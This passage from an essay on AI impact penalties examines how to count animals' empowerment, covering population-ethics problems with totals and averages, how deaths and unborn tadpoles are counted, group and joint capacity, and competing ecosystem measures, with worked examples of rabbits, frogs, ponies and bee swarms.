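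Doubling the population lowers $P$ by 1 whatever the value of $\xi$. To offset this, every animal would have to gain $1/\xi$ bits of power, which for $\xi = 1$ means having twice as many options. A newcomer leaves $P$ unchanged only if its power is unlimited, as one of the axioms requires, so every real birth lowers the score. A meadow with no animals has the highest score, because the sum is then 0 and $P$ is infinite.

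Heitzig and Potham did not design the rule for populations that grow and shrink. Their framework assumes a given set of humans, and they say that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large contexts, as they do in welfare theory. Their 2025 version adds that any other approach to alignment would face the same problems. Still, the effect could matter for people too, because a growing population could breach their suggested constraint that power must not decline, even though nobody had lost anything.

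The total has the opposite fault, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. *Repugnant Conclusion* (Arrhenius, 2013) quotes his original formulation. For any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Similarly, eight rabbits with 2 bits each total 16 bits, while 1,700 rabbits with 0.01 bits each total 17. A system that maximised the total would have a reason to replace eight rabbits in a meadow with 1,700 in hutches.

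Measuring empowerment in bits makes this somewhat worse. In population ethics, a life with enough suffering can have negative value, and adding it then lowers the total. Empowerment is never negative, so an animal's birth can't lower the total, however badly the animal lives.

Averages avoid the repugnant conclusion, but *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, by Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), cites the economist Tyler Cowen's objection that one can always raise an average by killing everyone below it. With the gate open, the four animals average 1.5 bits, and killing the rabbits raises the average to 3. With the gate closed, they average 1.75 bits, and killing the fox raises the average to 2. Replacing the sum inside $P$ with an average would stop births from lowering the score, but it would also introduce this problem.

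Another repair is to subtract a fixed critical level from each animal's bits before adding them up. With a critical level of 1.5, the eight free rabbits score 8 × 0.5 = 4, while the 1,700 caged ones score about −2,500, so the system no longer gains by filling hutches. But a rabbit with 1 bit now counts as −0.5, so the system has a reason to remove it, unless its death also appears in the score.

### Culling half the rabbits

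Suppose the system kills four of the eight rabbits and the survivors keep their 2 bits. The designer has to decide whether the dead stay in the count at 0 bits or drop out of it.

| Score | Before the cull | Dead kept at 0 bits | Dead left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| $P$, $\xi = 1$ | −1 | −2.32 | 0 |

If the designer keeps the dead in the count, each contributes $2^0 = 1$ to the sum and each survivor contributes 1/4. The sum rises from 2 to 5, so $P$ falls to −2.32. Leaving them out lowers the sum to 1 and raises $P$ to 0, so the cull looks like an improvement. Only the total is the same either way, because each dead individual adds 0 to it.

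Economists have met the same problem in measuring poverty. Kanbur and Mukherjee point out that common poverty measures fall when a poor person dies. They propose keeping the dead in a "relevant set" of everyone who would be alive today had they lived to a chosen age $L$, such as 80. Suppose a country has one rich person, who lives to 80, and one poor person, who lives to 40 and is then replaced by another. Half the living population is poor. The relevant set also includes the poor person who died early, so two thirds of it is poor.

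They acknowledge that $L$ is a normative choice and that lowering it from 80 to 70 could change which of two groups counts as poorer. Choosing a figure for rabbits is harder. If up to 90% of wild rabbits die in their first year, then with an $L$ of eight years, most of the rabbits on the roster would be dead.

The designer also has to give the dead a value. In Kanbur and Mukherjee's simplest version, the dead keep the income they had in life. If they kept their options in the same way, the four dead rabbits would stay at 2 bits and $P$ at −1, so killing them would add no penalty. *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy*, which studies the problem in a model with overlapping generations, notes that one can assign the dead a lower income instead, because dying early is itself a major deprivation. It also points out that Kanbur and Mukherjee's method assumes that adding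 the missing people would not change anyone else's income. This assumption is particularly doubtful for rabbits, since the four survivors may have 2 bits each only because they no longer share the grass with four others.

### Three ways to keep the count honest

The simplest remedy is a fixed roster. The system lists every animal on the day it starts work and keeps the dead on the list at 0 bits. The cull then lowers $P$, as it should. But if half the rabbits die each year, only about 3% of those listed are still alive after five years, and the system can harm the rest of the population without lowering $P$.

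Adding newborns to the list without ever removing the dead causes a different problem. When the list contains only the fox and the three rabbits, closing the gate raises $P$ by 0.38. If the list also contains 100 dead rabbits, closing the gate lowers the sum from 101.625 to 101.25 and raises $P$ by only 0.005. The rule still ranks the closed gate higher, but a penalty based on $P$ would shrink as the dead accumulated, while the reward for hay stayed the same.

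A better remedy is to draw up a new roster just before each action and count only the animals alive at that moment:

$$D_t = \sum_{i \in A_t} \max\left(O_i(s') - O_i(s),\, 0\right)$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of animals alive at time $t$, $s'$ is the baseline and $s$ is the result of the action. Each of the four rabbits killed goes from 2 bits to 0, so the penalty for the cull is 8. Rabbits born next week will be in the next set, and those that died last year are no longer included. This approach seems to handle killing well when combined with a stepwise baseline and a forecast of later effects.

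A roster of the animals alive when the system acts doesn't cover animals born later. Suppose the system treats a pond in winter with a chemical that adult frogs break down harmlessly but that leaves the next spring's tadpoles barely able to swim. The tadpoles aren't on the roster because they don't exist yet. By the time they hatch, the chemical is part of the baseline, so the system receives no penalty for harming them.

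The designer could include animals that will probably be born, but the action may change which ones these are. If the system delays spawning by a week, different males may fertilise different eggs, so no particular tadpole is worse off. Parfit discussed the human version, in which a woman can avoid having a child with a disability by postponing her pregnancy, though a different child will then be born. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, he held that the change of identity should make no difference. The obvious way to respect this is to add up the good in each outcome regardless of who has it, but that means using the total again, which brings back the problem of the hutches.

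The third remedy is to count expected lifetimes, so that killing an animal counts as removing the options it would have had in its remaining years. Heitzig and Potham's reverse order of calculation, which starts from each individual's lifetime, comes close to this, and they suggest that life expectancy could inform how much the future counts. Here too, the designer has to include the lost years in the calculation. With the other parameters set to 1 and every year counting equally, a rabbit with 2 bits for five years has a sum of 5 × 1/4 = 1.25 and a score of −0.32. If it dies after one year and the calculation stops there, the sum is 1/4 and the score rises to 2. If the four lost years are included at 0 bits, the sum is 4.25 and the score falls to −2.09.

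The natural way to count the lost years is by how long the animal would have lived under the baseline. The penalty then gives almost no protection to an animal that a fox would probably have caught within days. Someone who thinks a short remaining life matters less will accept this, but it also means the AI incurs little penalty for killing prey wherever predators are common.

### A pond with 63,669 eggs

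All three remedies run into problems when a species has thousands of young and most of them die. Dittrich, Huster and colleagues collected unusually complete figures for the common frog in *Matriline effects on metamorphic traits in a natural system* (2019). In April 2013 they found 57 clutches in a small forest pond in Bavaria. They fenced the pond and counted 2,414 froglets leaving it between 8 July and 29 August. An earlier study had put the average clutch at 1,117 eggs, which implies 63,669 eggs in all and a survival rate of 3.8%.

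These data come from one pond in one year, and the number of eggs is an estimate. But the rate is not unusual for a small frog. *Life history traits and reproductive ecology of North American chorus frogs*, a review, reports 5% survival in a natural population of one species, though rates varied widely between species and studies.

We can apply the scores by assuming that every egg hatches, each of the 57 females has one mate, and all 114 adults survive the summer. A tadpole gets 1 bit, a froglet 2 and an adult 3. An egg can do nothing, so the count starts at hatching.

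| Score | Before hatching | Just after hatching | End of August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals alive | 114 | 63,783 | 2,528 |
| Total | 342 | 64,011 | 5,170 |
| Average | 3 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| $P$, $\xi = 1$, dead left out | −3.83 | −14.96 | −9.27 |
| $P$, $\xi = 1$, dead kept at 0 bits | −3.83 | −14.96 | −15.92 |

With an inaction baseline, the ordinary course of the spring appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The table matters when the system can change that course. If it scoops out all the spawn before hatching, the average in late April is 3 instead of 1, and $P$ is 11 bits higher. Both scores therefore give it a reason to clear the pond, and the total also gives it a reason to bring in more spawn from elsewhere.

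Just after hatching, the tadpoles make up 99.5% of the total. Keeping an extra 1% of them alive adds 637 bits, which under a signed sum would more than offset killing every adult frog in the pond. Even at 0.01 bits per tadpole, the tadpoles together outweigh the adults. The fox and the three rabbits, with 6 or 7 bits between them, would have almost no influence on how the system ran the estate in late spring.

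Whether the death of 61,255 young frogs over the summer raises or lowers $P$ also depends on how the designer counts the dead. If the designer leaves them out, $P$ rises by 5.7 bits, which gives the system a reason to speed up the deaths. If they stay in at 0 bits, $P$ falls by about 1 bit, and they are still counted when the next year's tadpoles hatch.

The penalty also depends heavily on the date of the comparison. For destroying one clutch, it is 1,117 bits just after hatching but about 85 bits at the end of August, because an average clutch produces only 42 froglets. The August penalty might be even lower if the remaining tadpoles survive better with less competition for food.

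Counting expected lifetimes reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. If the average tadpole lives for 20 days, the tadpoles have about 1.27 million bit-days and the adults have about 125,000 over a whole year, so the tadpoles still make up 91% of the combined figure. If we instead weight each tadpole by its 3.8% chance of leaving the pond, the tadpoles make up 88%, because there are so many of them.

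The designer could start counting later, when froglets leave the water or when frogs first breed. This would stop tadpoles from dominating the count. But a system that poisoned every tadpole in May would be penalized only for the froglets or breeding frogs that failed to appear, and only if it predicted far enough ahead. Using species averages would limit all frogs together to one term, but the average would still fall whenever eggs hatched, unless the designer averaged only over adults.

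It seems more workable to protect individual animals and track the species' breeding separately than to combine both in a single sum. The roster of animals alive at the time of the action can protect individuals, including tadpoles, from the system's direct effects, with a limit on how much any one species contributes. A separate term can track whether the species is still breeding on the land, without treating each potential tadpole as someone who gains by existing. For frogs, this term could conveniently use the number of clutches, which one person can count in an afternoon. It would still need a good baseline, because the number in the Bavarian pond ranged from 19 to 103 between 2005 and 2018, and a low count in one spring would not by itself show that the system had done harm.

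## Measures for groups and ecosystems that cannot act as one

A count of clutches shows whether frogs are still breeding on the land, but it doesn't measure anyone's options. A designer who wants the penalty to depend only on options might try to measure what the frogs can do as a group. This makes sense for some groups, because several animals can do things together that none of them can do alone. But a group's options are not the sum of its members' options, and most groups of animals have no way of choosing among the options they have as a group.

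### What animals could do under one controller

Suppose four ponies stand behind a heavy gate that opens only while all four push it. If the other three are resting, one pony can't open the gate, so each pony has 0 bits of control over it and the sum is 0. Together they can open it or leave it shut, which is 1 bit. If all four are already pushing, any one of them can shut the gate by stopping. Each pony then has 1 bit and the sum is 4, although the group still has only 1 bit.

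Competition also makes the sum misleading. Suppose two rabbits want a burrow with room for one, and if both try to enter, they block each other and stay outside. Each rabbit can be in or out while the other stays away, so each has 1 bit. Because they can't both be inside, they have only three joint outcomes, which is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits rather than the 2 bits given by the sum.

These group figures, 1 bit and 1.58 bits, are joint capacities. Joint capacity is the empowerment a group would have if one controller chose all its members' actions together. Capdepuy and colleagues compare it with total capacity, in which the members act independently. For two animals with actions $A$ and $B$ and a resulting state $R$,

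$$C_{\text{total}} = \max_{p(a)\,p(b)} I(A,B;R), \qquad C_{\text{joint}} = \max_{p(a,b)} I(A,B;R)$$

The formulas differ only in what the maximum ranges over. Independent animals each have their own probabilities of acting, while a controller can link one animal's action to the other's. A controller could also leave the actions unlinked, so joint capacity is never smaller than total capacity.

The burrow has the same structure as one of the channels in Capdepuy and colleagues' paper. If each rabbit independently tries to enter half the time, each gets in alone a quarter of the time and the burrow stays empty the other half, which gives 1.5 bits. A controller can make the three outcomes equally likely, which gives about 1.58 bits. The gain is about 0.085 bits, but it requires about 0.082 bits of coordination, measured as the mutual information between the two rabbits' actions. Capdepuy and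 colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the coordination, and could only guess why it does in this case.

The table also includes their two agents on a line of tiles. The first column of figures gives each animal's bits on the assumption that all the others stay still.

| Situation | Sum of members' bits | Total capacity | Joint capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four ponies, one gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
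| Two rabbits, one burrow | 2 | 1.5 | 1.58 |
| Two agents on a line, touching | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| Two agents, one empty tile between them | 3.17 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two agents, two empty tiles between them | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

When the agents are on adjacent tiles, the sum is too low because each could move further if the other moved out of the way. When there is one tile between them, the sum is too high because they can't both step onto that tile. Ignoring coordination seems to cause a smaller error. Capdepuy and colleagues sampled from a grid of about 1.5 million channels, each with two agents, two actions per agent and four outcomes, and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity.

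The ponies reach 1 bit without coordination if each pushes 84% of the time, because the gate is then open half the time and their actions determine when. But no pony can open the gate whenever it wants. The measure describes what a controller could do by choosing every animal's actions, but a herd or population has no such controller. If the estate system fitted the ponies with collars that made them push on command, their joint capacity would still be 1 bit, even though they would no longer decide when to push.

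Animals can coordinate without a controller by responding to a shared signal, such as a whistle. Capdepuy and colleagues prove that, excluding the information already in the signal, the animals' actions carry no more information than independent actions could. The extra information therefore comes from whoever blows the whistle. If the estate system blows it, joint capacity counts the system's options as the animals' own.

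Heitzig and Potham mention groups only in a footnote. Their rule considers only the power of individuals, a condition they call individualism. As an alternative, they suggest defining a group's collective power by its ability to achieve collective goals, and combining the power of all possible groups. They don't develop the idea, but we can apply it to the ponies.

The measure for a group depends on how its members would behave if they had a given goal. Suppose all four ponies want the gate open, but each pushes only half the time, independently of the others, so the gate opens with probability 1/16 on each attempt. If they want it shut, they can rest, which always works. With $\zeta = 2$, the group's power is $\log_2(1 + 1/256)$, or about 0.006 bits. This seems a better description of four uncoordinated ponies than 1 bit. The drawback is the number of groups, which is 15 for four animals,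 counting each animal alone, and more than a million for 20. Each pony belongs to eight of the 15 groups, so one pony's death would change eight terms in the penalty.

### Which animals can decide as a group

A designer could reduce the number of groups by including only those that act as one. This requires a test for collective agency, a group's capacity to form and act on aims as one agent. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets out three conditions for agency that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed in their book *Group Agency*. An agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how they should be, and be able to process both and act on them. Pettit gives the example of a robot that sets bottles upright. It has to register each bottle's size and position and adjust its movements accordingly.

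List and Pettit apply the conditions to companies, trade unions, churches and governments. The conditions concern how a system works, whatever it is made of, so we can also apply them to animals.

A honeybee swarm looking for a nest comes closest to meeting them. When a colony divides, thousands of bees leave the hive and hang in a cluster while scouts search for a hollow tree. Seeley, Visscher and Passino, in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms*, describe how the biologist Martin Lindauer noticed bees dancing on the surface of such a cluster without the nectar or pollen that foragers carry. They were scouts, and their dances reported possible nest sites. Seeley and colleagues later labelled every bee in swarms of about 4,000 and filmed every dance to trace each scout's contribution to the decision.

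To test how well swarms choose, Seeley and Buhrman (2001) offered them five nest boxes, one of high quality and four that were only acceptable. The swarm chose the best box in four of five trials. Random choice would do this well less than 1% of the time, although five trials are too few to give a precise success rate. No scout has to compare all five boxes. A scout dances more strongly for a better box, which brings more scouts to inspect it, and the swarm prepares to leave once enough scouts have gathered at one site.

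*Independence and interdependence in collective decision making* (List, Elsholtz and Seeley, 2008) models how honeybee swarms choose a nest site, to find out why the process is so reliable. In the model, scouts depend on each other's dances to find sites but judge each site's quality for themselves. If they also copied one another's judgements, early mistakes could spread through the swarm. If they ignored the dances, they would have trouble agreeing on any site.

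The swarm therefore represents the available sites, prefers some to others and acts on the comparison. It also has options that no single bee has. If five hollow trees are suitable, the swarm can settle in any of them, which is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If the estate system fells four of them, the swarm can settle in only one, which is 0 bits. Each scout can still fly almost anywhere, so a measure of individual bees' options would capture very little of this loss.

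But the swarm tends to go to the best of the five trees, so a measure based on its actual behaviour, such as effective empowerment, would be close to 0 bits even before any tree is felled. The evidence for collective agency also covers only this one decision, which takes a few days.

A moving herd meets the conditions less clearly. The ecologist Herbert Prins watched African buffalo in Tanzania and reported that resting cows stand up, face a particular way and lie down again before the herd moves. The herd then leaves in roughly the average direction the cows faced, and may split if those directions differ sharply. In *Shared decision-making drives collective movement in wild baboons* (2015), Strandburg-Peshkin, Farine and colleagues used satellite collars to record the positions of 25 baboons in one Kenyan troop once a second. When some baboons moved off in slightly different directions,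 the others tended to go between them, but if the directions differed widely, the others chose one, usually the one with more baboons. High-ranking animals were no more likely than others to attract followers.

These groups process information and act together, but it is less clear that they share an aim. King, Douglas and colleagues tested this in *Dominance and affiliation mediate despotism in a social primate* (2008) by putting out patches of food for wild baboons in Namibia. The dominant male usually led his troop to the patch and ate the most, while many of the animals that followed him got little. A group term based on where the troop can go would mostly measure the dominant male's options, which the penalty already includes.

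A scattered population, such as voles living in separate territories, fails the test. Each vole represents its own surroundings and acts on its own hunger, but the voles do not pool this information or decide as a group. Their numbers may return to the same level after a hard winter because survivors have more food and raise more young, without any vole aiming at that level.

An orderly pattern does not show that a group has an aim, either. Salge and colleagues describe simulated agents that could sense only how many others were in each direction. Each agent's behaviour evolved to maximise that agent's empowerment, and the agents formed elaborate structures. Each agent needed neighbours to have anything to sense, but also needed enough room to move. A designer who saw only the structures might think the group was maintaining them on purpose.

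### Four measures for an ecosystem

An ecosystem includes animals that eat each other, as well as plants, soil and water, so it is even less likely than a scattered population to decide anything. A designer who wants an ecosystem term in the penalty has to replace the group's options with some other quantity. Four quantities are fairly natural candidates, but all of them can change independently of how well the animals are doing.

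The closest to the existing penalties is relative reachability, applied to states such as "more than 40 rabbits and at least 4 foxes". The term is then the average loss of reachability over a list of such states, but the designer has to decide who must be able to reach them. If it is the system, the term hardly protects foxes that the system could replace, like the frogs it could restock from a hatchery. If it is the ecosystem without the system's help, there are no plans to maximise over, so reachability becomes a forecast:

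$$R_0(s;y) = \Pr(\text{the populations pass through } y \text{ from } s \text{ if the system does nothing})$$

This forecast can make a disturbance look like an improvement. In the capped model of foxes and rabbits, populations settled at 50 rabbits and 5 foxes stay there, so they reach only one state. After a cull, they pass through several states on the way back, so the cull appears to increase reachability.

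Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, who count waterways among the others an agent should consider, offer another approach. In their formulas, the value function for a stream would be

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right]$$

A stream has no aims, so the designer has to invent the reward $r$. Suppose $r$ is 1 on each day that the flow stays above some threshold and 0 otherwise, and the daily discount factor is 0.99. The stream is then worth 100 if the flow always stays above the threshold and 70 if it is expected to fall short on 30% of days. These numbers measure what the designer wants from the stream. If the designer wants water for irrigation, the term measures an ecosystem service, a benefit that people get from nature.

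Conservationists might prefer species persistence. Let $q_k(s)$ be the probability that species $k$ still lives on the land $T$ years after state $s$, and $w_k$ its weight. The penalty is

$$D_{\text{species}} = \sum_k w_k \max\left(q_k(s') - q_k(s),\, 0\right)$$

If the system lowers the toads' chance of persisting from 0.9 to 0.6 and affects no other species, the deviation is $0.3\,w_k$. Unlike a penalty based on species averages, this one rises when the system kills part of a population and leaves the rest more vulnerable. A population can survive for decades in conditions that will eventually eliminate it, which ecologists call an extinction debt, so a $T$ of 20 years could miss the loss.

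The theoretical ecologist Robert Ulanowicz measured the flows of energy or material through a food web. If $T_{ij}$ is the flow from species $i$ to species $j$, $T$ is the total flow, and $T_{i\cdot}$ and $T_{\cdot j}$ are the flows out of $i$ and into $j$, his ascendency is

$$A = T \sum_{i,j} \frac{T_{ij}}{T} \log_2 \frac{T_{ij}\, T}{T_{i\cdot}\, T_{\cdot j}}$$

The sum is the mutual information between where a unit of energy comes from and where it goes. Empowerment also uses mutual information, but here nobody chooses an action and there is no maximum to take. Suppose 50 units pass from grass to rabbits and 50 from roots to voles. Knowing the food tells us which animal ate it, so the mutual information is 1 bit and the ascendency is 100. If rabbits and voles share both foods equally, the mutual information and the ascendency are both 0.

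Ulanowicz and his colleagues argued in *Quantifying sustainability* (2009) that higher ascendency isn't always better, because a lasting ecosystem also needs reserve pathways, which a highly ordered web lacks. A penalty on lost ascendency alone would not account for these pathways, and it could favour pollution. If fertiliser doubles the total flow through a pond from 100 to 200 and lowers the mutual information from 1 bit to 0.6, the ascendency rises from 100 to 120. Ulanowicz described eutrophication, the over-fertilising of water, as this kind of change, and it can leave fish without enough oxygen.

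| Measure | Can stay the same while animals fare worse | Can fall while animals fare better |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability of abundance states | Fences confine each rabbit to a small patch, but its numbers can change as before | A lasting contraceptive leaves 30 well-fed rabbits instead of 50 hungry ones |
| Value of a stream, based on flow | Warm waste water drives trout from most of the stream | Beavers reduce the flow but create pools for frogs and fish |
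| Species persistence | A breeding programme moves animals into cages and keeps every species safe | Toads can roam further after a fence comes down, but meet less often to breed |
| Ascendency | Rabbits eat the same grass in hutches, and foxes get the same number of rabbits | Rabbits and voles each gain a second food |

The last case is especially awkward. When an animal gains a second food, it is less tied to the first, which gives it more options but also makes the web less ordered and so lowers the ascendency.

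McShane (2018), in *Why Animal Welfare Is Not Biodiversity, Ecosystem Services, or Human Welfare*, found a similar gap in the Fifth Assessment Report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The report assesses the effects of warming on people's health, income and safety, but for animals it mostly considers the range, abundance and extinction of species. One passage mentions that some corals and fish suffer disturbances to their behaviour, navigation and ability to recognise predators, but adds that there is no evidence of these effects persisting on evolutionary time scales. McShane answers that this is no consolation if we care about the animals affected.

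She argues that biodiversity measures variety, not flourishing. Poor welfare lowers biodiversity only when it changes births or deaths enough to reduce variety, and animals may fare badly long before that. Her argument concerns welfare, but it also applies to options, since an animal can lose most of its options and still breed.

### Whether ecosystems have interests

An impact penalty could still include a term for ecosystems if they matter apart from the animals in them. The environmental philosopher J. Baird Callicott argued that they do in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). He followed the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who held that an action is right when it tends to preserve the integrity, stability and beauty of the biotic community. In Callicott's essay, the good of the community determines the value of its members, and hunting deer might be a duty where they are damaging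 the land.

In a penalty, this would turn individual weights into results of the ecosystem measure. If $E$ is the ecosystem's score, a rabbit's weight would be

$$w_i = E(\text{with rabbit } i) - E(\text{without rabbit } i)$$

This weight might be large for one of the last ten rabbits and negative for one of a thousand stripping a hillside. A negative weight would give the system a reason to kill the rabbit, whatever options the rabbit lost. Callicott later moderated his position and said that duties to the biotic community do not cancel older duties to smaller communities. Individuals could then keep their own weights, but the designer would need a rule for conflicts between the two kinds of duty.

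David Schlosberg extends Nussbaum's capabilities approach to ecosystems in *Defining Environmental Justice* (2007). He argues that a living system has its own integrity, and that people can do it an injustice by disrupting how it functions. This supports including an ecosystem term alongside the individual ones. It also makes predation easier to accept, since a fox hunting rabbits is part of how the system functions. But Schlosberg gives no rate for trading an ecosystem's integrity against bits of a rabbit's options.

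The strongest argument against ecosystems having interests comes from Harley Cahen's *Against the Moral Considerability of Ecosystems* (1988). Cahen accepts that something with goals might have interests without being conscious, but he denies that ecosystems have goals. He thinks an ecosystem's return to its earlier state after a disturbance is usually a by-product of organisms pursuing their own goals, even though it looks goal-directed. A vole population's recovery after a hard winter is an example. His argument applies less well to a honeybee swarm, because natural selection has probably shaped scouts' dances to benefit the colony. It would also be weaker if biologists showed that selection had shaped whole ecosystems to stay stable.

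Tom Regan objects for a different reason. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argues that each animal that is the subject of a life has rights, and that sacrificing such animals for the good of the biotic community would amount to "environmental fascism". He suggests that a community would probably survive if people respected the rights of the individuals in it. This is doubtful where harm falls on animals not yet born, as with the pond chemical and next spring's tadpoles, because a population can then disappear without anyone harming an animal alive at the time.

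Someone who rejects ecosystem interests might still want an ecosystem term as a proxy for the individuals living there. Nobody can calculate the options of every newt in a pond, but we can measure its water level. McShane considers this argument for the IPCC's measures and rejects it because those measures can improve while animals fare worse. Her objection seems decisive against relying on one general measure everywhere, but it is weaker against a local measure that somebody has checked, such as a water level below which most newts in that pond lose their breeding sites.

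### Counting a loss twice

These positions lead to different totals. Suppose the system can complete a task either by draining a pond, which makes the frogs lose 10 bits in total, or by flooding a bank, which makes the voles lose 15. The designer also has an ecosystem term, which assigns a deviation of 10 to draining the pond and 0 to flooding the bank. The system chooses the option with the smaller total. All the weights are invented.

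| View of the ecosystem term | Draining the pond | Flooding the bank | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has no interests (Cahen, Regan) | 10 | 15 | Drains the pond |
| Its good determines everything (Callicott in 1980) | 10 | 0 | Floods the bank |
| It matters alongside individuals (Schlosberg) | 20 | 15 | Floods the bank |
| It stands in for the frogs, which have no terms of their own | 10 | 15 | Drains the pond |
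| It stands in for the frogs, which also have their own terms | 20 | 15 | Floods the bank |

Regan would object to adding up the losses, since he doesn't think one animal's rights can be traded for another's gain. If a designer adds them anyway, the third and fifth rows have the same totals, but only the fifth involves double counting. The pond's loss is additional to the frogs' if the pond has interests of its own. But if the pond's term is only an estimate of the frogs' loss, adding it to their own bits counts that loss twice. The voles then lose their protection against flooding because nobody made an estimate for the bank.

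Counting everyone twice would only double the penalty, which the designer could correct by halving $\beta$. But in practice, only some places will have ecosystem terms, probably because people have studied those places more.

The formulas of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues allow this mistake, because a designer could include one value function for a trout and another for the stream it lives in. In their basic version, the value functions' probabilities add up to 1, so including the stream also reduces the weight on everyone else. In the version with a caring coefficient for each agent, the stream's term is added to the rest.

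For a group, one can try to add only what its members' terms leave out:

$$G = C_{\text{joint}} - \sum_i \mathfrak{E}_i$$

This correction is +1 bit for the four ponies when the others rest and −0.42 bits for the two rabbits at the burrow. Adding it prevents double counting, but also cancels the members' bits and leaves only the joint capacity. The penalty would then treat the group as one agent with one controller. This is reasonable for a swarm choosing a nest, where the designer could count the swarm once for that decision and leave out the scouts' bits for it. It is less suitable for the rabbits, because the penalty would no longer reflect which of them gets the burrow.

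For an ecosystem, a limit may work better than another term in the sum. The designer could penalize the system for losses to individual animals and separately forbid any action that lowers a species' chance of persisting for 50 years by more than one percentage point compared with doing nothing. The frogs would then appear in the sum only once, and an ecosystem gain could not offset a frog's loss. The limit would have to apply to all the system's actions together, since a hundred permitted actions could otherwise eliminate the species. This would still fall short of Schlosberg's view, because ecosystem damage within the limit would add nothing to the penalty.
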